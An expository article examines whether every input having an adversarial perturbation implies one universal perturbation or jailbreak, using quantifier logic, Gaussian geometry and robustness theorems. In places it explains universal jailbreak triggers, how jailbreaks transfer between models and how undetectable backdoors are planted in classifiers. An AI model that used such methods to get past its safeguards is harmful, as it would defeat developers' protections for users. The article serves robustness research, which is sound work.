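# Does per-input adversarial vulnerability imply a universal jailbreak in neural networks?

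## Adversarial perturbations, universal perturbations and jailbreaks

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong or forbidden output. For example, adding a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a whale can make a neural network that had classified it correctly label it a turtle, though a person still sees a whale. With a chatbot, the change is usually extra text around a request, and the forbidden output is an answer the developers trained it not to give.

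Attackers can compute an adversarial perturbation for nearly any single image. In 2016 researchers showed that one fixed pattern can fool a classifier on most images. Whether the first weakness implies the second depends on what "every", "small" and "fools" mean. The same is true for chatbots, where the question is whether one prompt can undo every refusal if each refusal has some prompt that undoes it.

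### The shortest route across a decision boundary

A classifier is a function k that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with a label. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes, and fooling the classifier means moving the point across it.

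The norm of a perturbation measures its size. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 as an example of the ℓ∞ limits used in earlier image work. Under that limit, no colour value may shift by more than about 3 percent of its range, but all may shift at once.

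A tailored perturbation is one that the attacker computes for a particular input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the shortest one, the r that solves

min ‖r‖₂ such that k(x + r) ≠ k(x).

For a linear classifier the answer is exact. Let the label depend only on the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a fixed vector and b a fixed number. The boundary is then flat, the shortest route to it runs at right angles, and

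r* = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂².

The vector w is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary. An attacker can move any input across the boundary by subtracting a multiple of w if the input is on the positive side, or adding one if it is on the negative side. The size of the multiple depends on the input. A universal direction is a vector that fools the classifier on most inputs when the attacker may choose, for each input, whether to add or subtract it. Every linear classifier has one if the size limit is large enough.

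The boundaries of real networks curve, so the normal can point in different directions near different images. DeepFool therefore works in steps. It replaces the network near the current point with its best linear approximation, takes the perpendicular step for that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) points out that the shortest perturbation must meet even a curved boundary at a right angle, and DeepFool's output need not do so. Its output may therefore not be the shortest perturbation, so the distances it reports are upper bounds. Even these are tiny. On photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations that averaged 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the length of the image. Handwritten digits required larger perturbations, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports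 that for one well-trained digit classifier, changes below 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to change the label of over 90 percent of test images.

### One perturbation for each input, or one for all of them

Fix a size limit ξ. A network has per-input vulnerability if every input has some perturbation within the limit that fools it. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", that is

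∀x ∃v with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ: k(x + v) ≠ k(x).

Universal vulnerability, taken strictly, reverses the order:

∃v with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ ∀x: k(x + v) ≠ k(x).

Hardly anyone works with the strict version. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, wanted a vector that fools the classifier on "most" images, and they kept the quotation marks. Their definition has two conditions:

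‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over images x from some distribution μ, and p picks the norm. The quantity 1 − δ is the fooling rate that the attacker demands. With δ = 0.2, the perturbation may fail on one image in five and still count. (Their own perturbations fooled networks on roughly 78 to 94 percent of new images.) No particular rate marks the point where a perturbation becomes universal, as Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, remark in a footnote; it depends on context.

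Some papers define universality using "any" or "all". *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) defines a trigger as a word sequence that forces a chosen prediction when attached to any input from a dataset. But it minimises the average loss over the dataset and reports the accuracy that remains. So "universal" is shorthand for a claim about a distribution, a size limit and a rate. A single image on which the perturbation fails would refute strict universality, which makes the strict question too easy. The harder question is whether per-input vulnerability implies that some single perturbation has a high fooling rate.

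For an input x, let the fooling set F(x) be the set of all allowed perturbations that fool the model on x. Per-input vulnerability means that every F(x) has at least one member. Strict universality means that a single perturbation v belongs to every F(x), while the usual definition requires only that v belong to F(x) for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, illustrate this by moving every input to the origin and looking for places where the fooling sets overlap. They call v a k-common perturbation if it fools some group of k inputs. Per-input vulnerability guarantees that perturbations with k = 1 exist, but not that any exist with k = 2.

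Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, consider that smallest case. One input has a perturbation δ₁ that fools the network, another has δ₂, and no single perturbation works on both. A program that checks inputs one at a time finds each vulnerable, so it cannot certify that the pair is safe from a shared attack. Their verifier therefore tracks both inputs through the network together.

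To quantify the gap, let A(x, v) be 1 if v fools the model on x and 0 otherwise, and let E denote the average over inputs. If an attacker can choose a different perturbation for each input, the best achievable success rate is E[maxᵥ A(x, v)]. If the attacker must use the same perturbation for every input, it is maxᵥ E[A(x, v)]. The second rate is never higher, because the first attacker can also choose the same v every time. Xu and Singh use the same pair of expressions, with a training loss in place of A, and prove a chain of bounds between them by letting k grow. The first rate can equal 1 while the second is close to 0 if the fooling sets barely overlap. How much they overlap in trained networks is an empirical question.

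### What changes for a language model

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompt intended to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. Here, a jailbreak must also succeed, meaning that the model complies with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Moving from images to jailbreaks changes nearly every term in the definitions above.

Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a token (a word or word fragment, the unit in which the model reads) slightly, as they could brighten a pixel, and can only replace it with another token. The attacker therefore has to search among combinations of tokens instead of moving gradually towards a decision boundary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and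 colleagues (2025) observed that automated attacks of the time typically fell well short of complete success even on undefended language models, whereas attacks on undefended image classifiers almost always succeeded. However, a failed search is weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed members of the fooling set.

Text attacks also have no obvious equivalent of ξ, the limit on a perturbation's size. Rando and colleagues note that researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, whereas earlier work allowed only small changes to each image. Length is the nearest thing to a size limit, and longer attacks can do more damage. When Wallace and colleagues attacked a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2 percent to 46 percent with one added word, 29.1 percent with three and 13 percent with ten. Without any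 limit, some "attacks" become trivial and reveal little, such as asking a chatbot to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker has just supplied.

Universality needs a new definition for text, because one vector of fixed size does not fit sentences of different lengths. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes one solution, which applies the same small shift to the internal vector of every token. Wallace and colleagues instead attached the same words to every input, and jailbreak research mostly follows them. In this narrow sense, a universal jailbreak is one fixed text that works across many forbidden requests. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts such "master keys" with jailbreaks for a single request, but also counts systematic transformations of the request as universal. Safety testers often use the term for a whole strategy. A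 template or strategy lets the final text vary with the request, so claiming that one exists is weaker than claiming that a single fixed string works.

The attack is also one-sided, because a jailbreaker only needs to move the model from refusal to compliance. Making an image classifier err on everything requires pushing dogs out of the dog region and cats out of the cat region, and a vector that does one may push other images deeper into their own regions. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) formalised this one-sided setting, with spam filtering as the main example. Spammers want spam to pass as honest mail and never the reverse, so only one class needs protection.

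One-sidedness removes an obstacle to universality. In the linear classifier above, a long enough step along −w fools every input of interest if they all lie on the positive side, but it is useless against inputs on the negative side. Wallace and colleagues found the same split in a trained film-review classifier, where they needed one trigger to turn positive verdicts negative and another to turn negative verdicts positive. The second trigger cut accuracy from 86.6 to 23.6 percent. One-sidedness also allows a worthless defence, such as a chatbot that avoids jailbreaks by refusing every request. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a classifier which puts everything in the protected class is perfectly robust there but always wrong about the other class.

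Last, someone has to decide whether the attack worked. For a classifier, this only requires comparing two labels. A chatbot's reply may fall in what Schwinn and colleagues describe as a grey area between outright refusal, an agreeable but incorrect answer and explicitly harmful content. Researchers often use another language model to judge the reply, and Rando and colleagues criticize many such set-ups for counting any reply other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A lenient judge enlarges every fooling set, so it can make a jailbreak look universal when a stricter judge would not.

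### Across requests and across models

A perturbation is universal if it works on many inputs to one model, and it transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was computed for. NIST and "Universal adversarial perturbations" (2016) both distinguish the two properties. The paper calls its perturbations "doubly universal" because they also fooled other networks to a considerable extent. News reports of a jailbreak that "works on everything" tend to conflate the two.

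An attack that works across many inputs can fail entirely on other models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues studied more than 40 models that read both images and text. They could always optimise a single image to make the attacked model answer a wide range of harmful requests, but the image had little or no effect on other models. Images they optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, even on requests held back from the optimisation, but jailbroke no models outside the group. Conversely, Park and colleagues found that perturbations tailored to individual photographs transferred between image classifiers much better than universal ones did.

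*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an algebraic explanation. Suppose one network turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and outputs w·φ(x), while a second network rotates the internal vector and adjusts w to compensate. Both compute the same function, so any change to x affects them identically, but the same change made directly to their internal vectors generally affects them differently. If the rotation is random in H dimensions, the ratio of the effect on the second network to the effect on the first has mean zero and variance 1/H. With H = 4,096, the ratio's typical size is under 2 percent. Gupta and colleagues argue that images act on vision-language models rather like changes to internal vectors, while text is an input that the models share. Their text attacks did transfer, but unevenly, with success rates from 0 to 100 percent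 on models outside the attacked pair.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) likewise found that the transfer of a text jailbreak depends on how strong it is on the first model and how similarly the two models represent the same prompts. Because transfer depends partly on the similarity between models, a universal jailbreak for one model could fail on every other model, so failed transfer does not count against universality. Wide transfer does not establish universality either, since a jailbreak may work on many models but only for one request.

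### The competing views

Some hold that inferring universal vulnerability from per-input vulnerability is a fallacy, because every input can have a perturbation that fools the model without any single perturbation working for every input. Others think the geometry of trained networks justifies the inference, because their decision boundaries bend in related ways around different inputs. Another argument is that training by gradient descent, which reduces error step by step, leaves a network with an adversarial direction that many inputs share. For language models, there is a separate argument that a long enough prompt may steer the model so thoroughly that one text can work for every request. Opponents of these three arguments hold that developers can remove universal vulnerability even while each input still has some perturbation that fools the model.

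## The view that the inference is a quantifier-shift fallacy

The step from per-input to universal vulnerability has the form of a well-known mistake in logic. Fallacy Files, in *Quantifier-Shift Fallacy*, an entry in an online catalogue of bad arguments, gives the form as

∀x ∃y Rxy, therefore ∃y ∀x Rxy,

where R is any relation between two things. Everyone has a mother, but it does not follow that some woman is everyone's mother. Every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all of them. If Rxy means "y fools the model on x", the premise is per-input vulnerability and the conclusion is strict universal vulnerability.

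The mistake is easy to miss in ordinary English because "There is a jailbreak for every request" can mean either that each request has its own jailbreak or that a single jailbreak works on all of them. Fallacy Files attributes the fallacy's appeal partly to this kind of ambiguity and partly to the fact that the reverse inference is valid. If one perturbation fools the model on every input, then every input has a perturbation that fools the model.

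The reverse step also works for rates, since a single perturbation never fools more inputs than perturbations tailored to each input. If a developer proved that 95 percent of inputs have no adversarial perturbation within the size limit, then no universal perturbation within that limit could fool more than 5 percent of them.

The forward step can lead from a logical truth to a false conclusion. The University of Washington logic handout *The Order of Mixed Quantifiers* gives an example using identity. "Everything is identical to something" is a logical truth, because each thing is identical to itself, but "There is something to which everything is identical" is false unless only one thing exists.

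Logical form settles only whether per-input vulnerability entails a single perturbation that works on every input. Showing that it also need not give any single perturbation a high fooling rate requires an example in which tailored perturbations nearly always succeed and the best single perturbation nearly always fails. The research literature is at least consistent with such an example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that a perturbation computed for one input is not guaranteed to work on another. Park and colleagues treat universality as an extra constraint on the attacker. How much this constraint lowers the attacker's success rate depends on the model, and in some models the rate falls nearly to zero.

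### A separate suffix for every request

Suppose that a chatbot should refuse n requests, x₁ to xₙ, and that an attacker may append one of n suffixes, v₁ to vₙ. Suffix i makes the chatbot comply with request i and has no effect on any other request. In the notation used earlier, A(xᵢ, vⱼ) is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. An attacker who picks the suffix after seeing the request always succeeds, while an attacker who must commit to one suffix succeeds on one request in n:

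E[maxᵥ A(x, v)] = 1, but maxᵥ E[A(x, v)] = 1/n.

The best universal suffix has a fooling rate of 1 percent with 100 requests and one in a million with a million requests. No example with n equally likely requests could have a larger gap, because a suffix that breaks any request breaks at least one in n. The example has the same structure as the handout's identity case, since each request matches only its own suffix.

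A model would behave like this if it had a different password for each forbidden topic. An attacker could then paste all the passwords into one long message, which would be a universal jailbreak if the model complied whenever the right password appeared anywhere in the text. The example rules this out by allowing only the n listed suffixes. A tight length limit would also rule it out, as would a model that accepted a password only when it stood alone. Jailbreak research rarely limits what the attacker may write, so the restriction to listed suffixes is the example's weakest assumption when applied to chatbots.

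### Two classes and a flat boundary

A linear classifier needs no such restriction on the attacker, other than a limit on size. Take the two-label classifier from earlier, f(x) = w·x + b, with w scaled to length 1, and suppose that half of the inputs fall on each side of the boundary. Every input has a tailored perturbation along w or against it, but a fixed vector v changes every score by the same amount:

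f(x + v) = f(x) + w·v.

So v can turn positive scores negative or negative scores positive, but never both. One vector can therefore fool the classifier on at most half of the inputs, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) observe in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. Suppose b = 0 and each coordinate of the data independently follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Perturbations of length 3 tailored to each input then succeed on 99.7 percent of inputs, while the best single vector of that length succeeds on 49.9 percent.

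This gap is much smaller than the one between 1 and 1/n, and it narrows as the number of labels grows. A linear classifier with L labels scores each label and returns the highest-scoring one. A long enough step in a suitable direction raises one label's score above the rest for practically every input. The step fails only on inputs that already had that label, so if the labels are equally common, its fooling rate is about 1 − 1/L, or 99.9 percent with 1,000 labels. However, the step may have to be far longer than the attacker's size limit allows.

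The counterexample does not apply to a one-sided attack. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) studies an attacker who tries only to move inputs from the positive region into the negative one. When the negative region is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), a positive input at distance m from the boundary has a tailored perturbation within the limit ε exactly when m ≤ ε. The single vector −εw moves all of these inputs across the boundary, so its fooling rate equals that of the best tailored attack. With Gaussian data and b = 0, both rates are 68 percent for ε = 1, 95 percent for ε = 2 and 99.7 percent for ε = 3.

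The single vector works so well because no input can overshoot. An input close to the boundary needs only a short step, but a long one also works because the negative region is unbounded. Jailbreaks are also one-sided attacks, so the two-class example is not an argument against universal jailbreaks.

### A ball in the middle of the data

A one-sided attack can still fail to be universal if inputs can overshoot. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image of a handwritten digit. Their mean is the origin, but almost all of them lie in a thin shell far from it. An input's squared norm is the sum of 784 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so a typical norm is about √784 = 28, and roughly two thirds of inputs have a norm within 0.7 of that.

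As a toy jailbreak, now suppose that the model errs only inside a ball of radius 26.4 centred at the origin, complying there and refusing everywhere else. The ball has an enormous volume but holds just 1 percent of the inputs.

The shortest tailored perturbation for an input x outside the ball points straight at the origin:

r(x) = −(‖x‖ − 26.4) x/‖x‖.

For a typical input its length is about 1.6. With a limit of 3, the attacker can reach the ball from any input whose norm is at most 29.4. That covers about 97 percent of inputs, including the 1 percent already inside the ball, so this model is vulnerable per input by any reasonable standard. With the same limit, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that an attacker can reach any error region holding 1 percent of such data from at least 75 percent of inputs.

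Suppose instead that the attacker must add the same vector v, of length 3, to every input. The new squared norm is

‖x + v‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·v + ‖v‖².

The last term always adds 9. The middle term averages zero, with a standard deviation of 6, because most inputs are nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. A typical input's squared norm therefore rises from 784 to about 793, but it would have to fall below 695 for the input to enter the ball. The vector moves about 93 percent of inputs away from the origin. After the shift, the ball holds about half a percent of the inputs, fewer than before.

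Choosing v more cleverly cannot help. The reason is a theorem from Anderson (1955), *The integral of a symmetric unimodal function over a symmetric convex set*. A set K is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, and symmetric about the origin if it contains −x whenever it contains x. For Gaussian data X with mean zero and any K that has both properties, Anderson's inequality gives

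P(X + v ∈ K) ≤ P(X ∈ K) for every vector v.

A ball around the origin is convex and symmetric, so no single vector, however long, can bring more than 1 percent of the inputs into it.

Fogarty (2026), in *Gaussian comparison above the median*, includes a short proof for the Gaussian case. Let G(v) be the probability that X + v lands in K, and let H(v) = Φ⁻¹(G(v)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. A known result, the Ehrhard–Borell inequality, implies that H is concave when K is convex. So the value of H halfway between two shifts is at least the average of its values at those shifts. The shift halfway between v and −v is no shift at all, hence

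H(0) ≥ ½H(v) + ½H(−v).

K and the Gaussian distribution are both symmetric, so H(−v) = H(v) and the right-hand side equals H(v). Since Φ⁻¹ is increasing, G(0) ≥ G(v), which is the inequality.

Pinelis (2022), in *Exact lower and upper bounds for shifts of Gaussian measures*, shows that for standard Gaussian data, any symmetric convex region shifted by a length t keeps at least a fraction e^(−t²/2) of its original probability. With t = 3, a region that starts at 1 percent keeps at least about 0.011 percent. The ball's half a percent is well above this minimum.

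The attacker's success rate is barely higher if every change of label counts as a success, as in the 2016 definition of a universal perturbation. Inputs that v pushes out of the ball then count too, but only 1 percent of inputs start there, so the total stays below 2 percent.

The attacker could also fix only a direction and choose the length and sign separately for each input. Moving an input x along that direction leaves the perpendicular part of x unchanged, so x can reach the ball only if the norm of that part is at most 26.4. This holds for about 1.1 percent of inputs. With no limit on length, the attacker would need to choose freely within a subspace of about 89 dimensions to reach the ball from half of the inputs. Dohmatob and colleagues similarly use a ball to show that their lower bound on the success of low-dimensional attacks cannot hold for every step length.

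Perturbations of length 3 tailored to each input move 75 percent of inputs into a half-space that also holds 1 percent of the data, and a single vector of length 3 along the normal moves just as many. The ball is more vulnerable than the half-space to per-input perturbations (97 percent against 75) but far less vulnerable to a single vector (half a percent against 75). A higher per-input success rate therefore does not show that a model is more vulnerable to a universal attack.

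A single perturbation can fail on most inputs even when all the tailored perturbations share a direction. If the ball is replaced with a thin flat layer through the origin that also holds 1 percent of the inputs, every shortest tailored perturbation lies along the same line, and a length of 3 is enough for 99.7 percent of inputs. But the layer is convex and symmetric, so by Anderson's inequality no single vector can move more than 1 percent of inputs into it, because a vector that moves one input into the layer carries others past it or leaves them short.

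Both examples depend on where the error region sits. Anderson's inequality requires a region symmetric about the average of the data. If the ball moves away from the origin and grows so that it still holds 1 percent of the inputs, the side facing the origin flattens. In the limit, the ball becomes a half-space, and adding the same vector to every input moves 75 percent of them into it. An error region that surrounds the average input is peculiar, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect training to produce one.

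### Perturbations that depend on a secret

A designer can also build a network in which each perturbation works only on its own input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key flip the decision on any application by changing a few details.

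One of their constructions relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check. The altered classifier treats a small part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns the answer the key holder has chosen, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The key holder can alter any input to carry a valid signature, so every input has an adversarial perturbation.

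The signature covers the chosen answer and everything in the input outside the small part reserved for the signature. A signature made for one loan application therefore will not work on an application with a different name or income, unless someone can forge signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a property they call non-replicability, which means that seeing altered inputs, even many of their own choosing, does not help an observer without the key to alter a new one. If one input's signature also worked on an appreciable share of other inputs, an observer could copy it to them, which would contradict the theorem.

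Non-replicability does not prove that no universal perturbation exists. It limits what an observer can compute in reasonable time, so a signature valid for every message could exist without anyone being able to find it. A designer could add such a master signature to a secure scheme and keep the scheme secure, provided the signature was hard enough to compute. Non-replicability also covers only the planted perturbations, so the altered classifier would normally keep any universal perturbation the original had. A clean counterexample therefore has to start from a classifier with no adversarial perturbations of the relevant size. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that every input to the altered classifier then has an adversarial perturbation, but no efficient algorithm without the key can find one for any input.

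A simpler construction, presented as a warm-up, supports a firmer conclusion about universality. The network divides the numbers in its input into n groups and checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even. It misbehaves only if all n results match a hidden pattern. An attacker who knows the pattern can make any input match by changing at most one number per group, plus one more to select the output, but which groups need a change depends on the input.

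If an attacker applies the same set of changes to every input, altering at most n + 1 numbers, and every group contains more numbers than that, then at least one number in each group stays unchanged. If the signs of the original numbers are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each group matches with probability one half after the change, whatever the change was. All n groups match with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 20 that is less than one in a million, even though every input has some set of changes that works for it. Unlike the signature argument, this calculation does not rely on any problem being hard to compute, but it does assume that the original classifier was robust and that the inputs look like coin flips, which photographs and sentences do not.

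In the same paper, Goldwasser and colleagues also plant a backdoor of the opposite kind. Their network returns the sign of a weighted sum of many cosine functions of the input, each with a random frequency. The key holder adds the same secret vector to every input. This shifts each cosine by almost exactly half a period, so every term in the sum changes sign and the answer flips. The vector flips inputs of both classes, which no single vector can do to a two-class linear classifier. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the vector by subtraction and use it on any other input.

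Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one, even with full access to its weights and training data. An auditor who searched for a universal perturbation and found none would therefore not have proved that the network lacked one. So when every input has an adversarial perturbation, the perturbations may differ from input to input, as with signatures, or may all be the same vector, as with the cosines.

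### An invalid argument can have a true conclusion

In these examples, every network with a large gap between tailored and universal attacks was designed to have that gap. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish planted backdoors from the adversarial perturbations that arise in ordinary training, which generally have to be larger and which anyone can exploit without a key. A trained network uses the same weights for every input, so attacks that work on different inputs may have something in common. The counterexamples prove that per-input vulnerability alone does not guarantee such a common element, but they leave open whether trained networks have one.

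The universal perturbations found in 2016 are direct evidence that the conclusion is often true for image classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred from them that the decision boundaries near different images must be geometrically correlated. The inference can be fallacious without casting doubt on that evidence, but testing inputs one at a time and finding each one vulnerable is not enough to show that a universal attack exists.

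Extra premises can rescue an argument of this form, as an example from Fallacy Files shows. In one of his proofs of God's existence, Thomas Aquinas moves from the claim that everything that might not exist fails to exist at some time to the claim that at some time nothing existed, which is an invalid quantifier shift. If there are finitely many things, nothing returns once it has gone, and nothing new appears, then it does follow that the world will eventually be empty, but Aquinas needed it to have been empty in the past. For neural networks, the missing premise has to concern how much the fooling sets of different inputs overlap, and the number of vulnerable inputs does not establish that.

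## What theorems on unavoidable adversarial examples prove

The strongest support for per-input vulnerability comes from theorems showing that, under stated assumptions, nearly every input must have an adversarial perturbation. Some of these theorems cover every possible classifier on a certain kind of data. If the data are Gaussian, such a theorem can't also guarantee a universal perturbation, because the guarantee would have to hold for the ball in the earlier example, where any single vector fails on nearly every input. Other theorems cover only neural networks with random or nearly random weights. A theorem limited to these networks might also guarantee a universal perturbation, and the simplest of them do have one.

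### Small error regions that lie close to almost everything

In a space with many dimensions, a region can hold a tiny share of the data and still lie close to nearly all of it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Take a sphere of radius 1 and all the points within 0.1 of its southern half, measured along the surface. On an ordinary globe they cover 55 percent of the surface. For a sphere in n dimensions and a distance ε, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use the lower bound

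1 − √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

With n = 784 and ε = 0.1, this is 98.7 percent. An isoperimetric inequality extends the bound to other shapes. If a region covers at least half of the sphere, at least as much of the sphere lies within ε of it as lies within ε of the southern half. So if a classifier gives some label to at most half of the sphere, nearly every point with that label is within ε of a point with a different label, whatever the shape of the decision boundary.

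To compare this with universality, let B be the error region, and let B − v be the set of inputs that the vector v moves into it. The success rate of tailored perturbations is the probability of the union of these shifted copies of B over all allowed v, while the success rate of a single vector v is the probability of one copy, B − v. Isoperimetric inequalities give a lower bound on the probability of the union, but many copies with small probabilities can reach that bound together, so it doesn't imply that any single copy has a large probability.

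### What the data have to look like

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, worked with data they could describe exactly: points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A network had to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, yet the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they could find was 0.18. For comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Their theorem holds for any model. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

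Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

which is 0.10 for an error rate of 1 percent in 500 dimensions.

The theorem applies only when the error rate μ is above zero. A simpler network, whose neurons square their inputs, learned the task perfectly from the same amount of data and had no adversarial examples on the spheres. When Gilmer and colleagues cut its training set to one million points, adversarial examples appeared, although its error rate was still too low to measure by sampling. This network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, so it gives x and −x the same label, and the shortest adversarial perturbations for those two inputs point in opposite directions. A network can therefore have errors close to almost every input without the shortest perturbations that reach them sharing a direction.

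Images don't lie on spheres, so Shafahi and colleagues also treated the cube of all images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. They assume that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number U, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier gives the class at most half of the cube, then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial perturbation of length at most ε, with probability at least

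1 − U · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.97 percent, and the diagonal of a 784-dimensional cube is 28. But real image classes are far from evenly spread. If each of the 784 pixels varied over only a tenth of its range, U could be 10⁷⁸⁴, and the bound would stay below zero until ε reached about 17, more than half the diagonal.

Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged images to separate the effect of dimension from the effect of the data's spread. Replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels increases the dimension, but the best achievable robustness relative to the length of the image vector stays the same. Small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection were far easier to attack than enlarged digits of nearly the same dimension, even after adversarial training (training on adversarially perturbed inputs). They attribute this to the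 greater variety of the photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the size of perturbation allowed and the norm used to measure it.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the assumption about density with one about how images are generated. It assumes that a smooth function g turns a Gaussian vector z with d coordinates into an image g(z). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and no label covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier, more than 80 percent of images can each be misclassified after a perturbation of length at most 2L. On the same scale, a typical image has length about √d.

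In their experiments on CIFAR-10, this guarantee implied that a quarter of the images have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 10 percent of the image's length. In practice, 0.023 percent was enough for a quarter of the images on a standard network, and 0.2 percent on an adversarially trained one. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap with handwritten digits. An error region holding 1 percent of the digits could lie at an average distance of 6.59, but a trained network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at an average distance of 1.3. In both cases, most of the vulnerability must come from the networks and their training, about which these theorems assume nothing.

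Fawzi and colleagues also prove that a single perturbation of an image can fool two accurate classifiers at once. This theorem is about transfer between classifiers, and the attacker still chooses the perturbation after seeing the image. Their model of images doesn't easily yield a universal perturbation either. If the decision boundary is flat in the space of z, adding one fixed vector r to z can change the label of every image on one side. But the change in the image itself is g(z + r) − g(z), which generally differs from image to image.

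The most general of these results comes from Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*. It requires each class to satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, a condition that forces concentration of measure and that holds for Gaussians, spheres and images from smooth generators. If a class has noise level σ and the classifier errs on a share e of it, accuracy under attack collapses once perturbations are longer than

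σ√(2 log(1/e)).

For an error rate of 1 percent, this is about 3σ. An attacker who may change all 784 pixels needs to change each by only about a tenth of σ. Dohmatob attacked a network that read handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy. As the allowed change grew, accuracy fell slowly at first and then collapsed. This fits the theorem but doesn't prove that digits meet its condition.

It is still unknown whether photographs meet any of these conditions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that a class concentrated in a small part of the space violates them, in which case theory can't determine whether adversarial examples are inevitable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the bound for the sphere as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classification is impossible.

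### One vector against many, for Gaussian data

Two known theorems together show how much the two kinds of vulnerability can differ for Gaussian data. Let X be standard Gaussian, let the error region K have probability p, and let r be the maximum perturbation length.

The limit on a single vector comes from statistics. Suppose a statistician receives one point, knows that it came from either X or X + v, and guesses X + v whenever the point lies in K. The false-alarm rate is p, and the detection rate is P(X + v ∈ K), which is exactly the success rate of v as a universal perturbation. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test with the highest detection rate for a given false-alarm rate is the one that guesses X + v when the ratio of the two probability densities is large enough. For a vector v of length r, that ratio at a point x is

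e^(v·x − r²/2).

The likelihood ratio of shifted to unshifted data grows with v·x, so the K with the highest detection rate is a half-space where v·x exceeds some threshold. Along the direction of v, the data follow a standard bell curve and the half-space begins at −Φ⁻¹(p). Adding v moves every point a distance r in that direction, so the detection rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. This is the largest share of inputs that any single vector of length r can move into a region of probability p.

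For tailored perturbations, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Fawzi and colleagues also use, gives the same expression as a minimum. Writing Kʳ for the set of inputs within distance r of K, the two results combine to

P(X + v ∈ K) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r) ≤ P(X ∈ Kʳ).

With p = 1 percent, the middle value is 9 percent for r = 1, 37 percent for r = 2 and 75 percent for r = 3. No single vector can exceed this value, but tailored perturbations can always reach it. If K is a half-space and v points straight into it, all three quantities are equal. For the ball, a single vector achieves far less than the middle value, and tailored perturbations achieve well above it.

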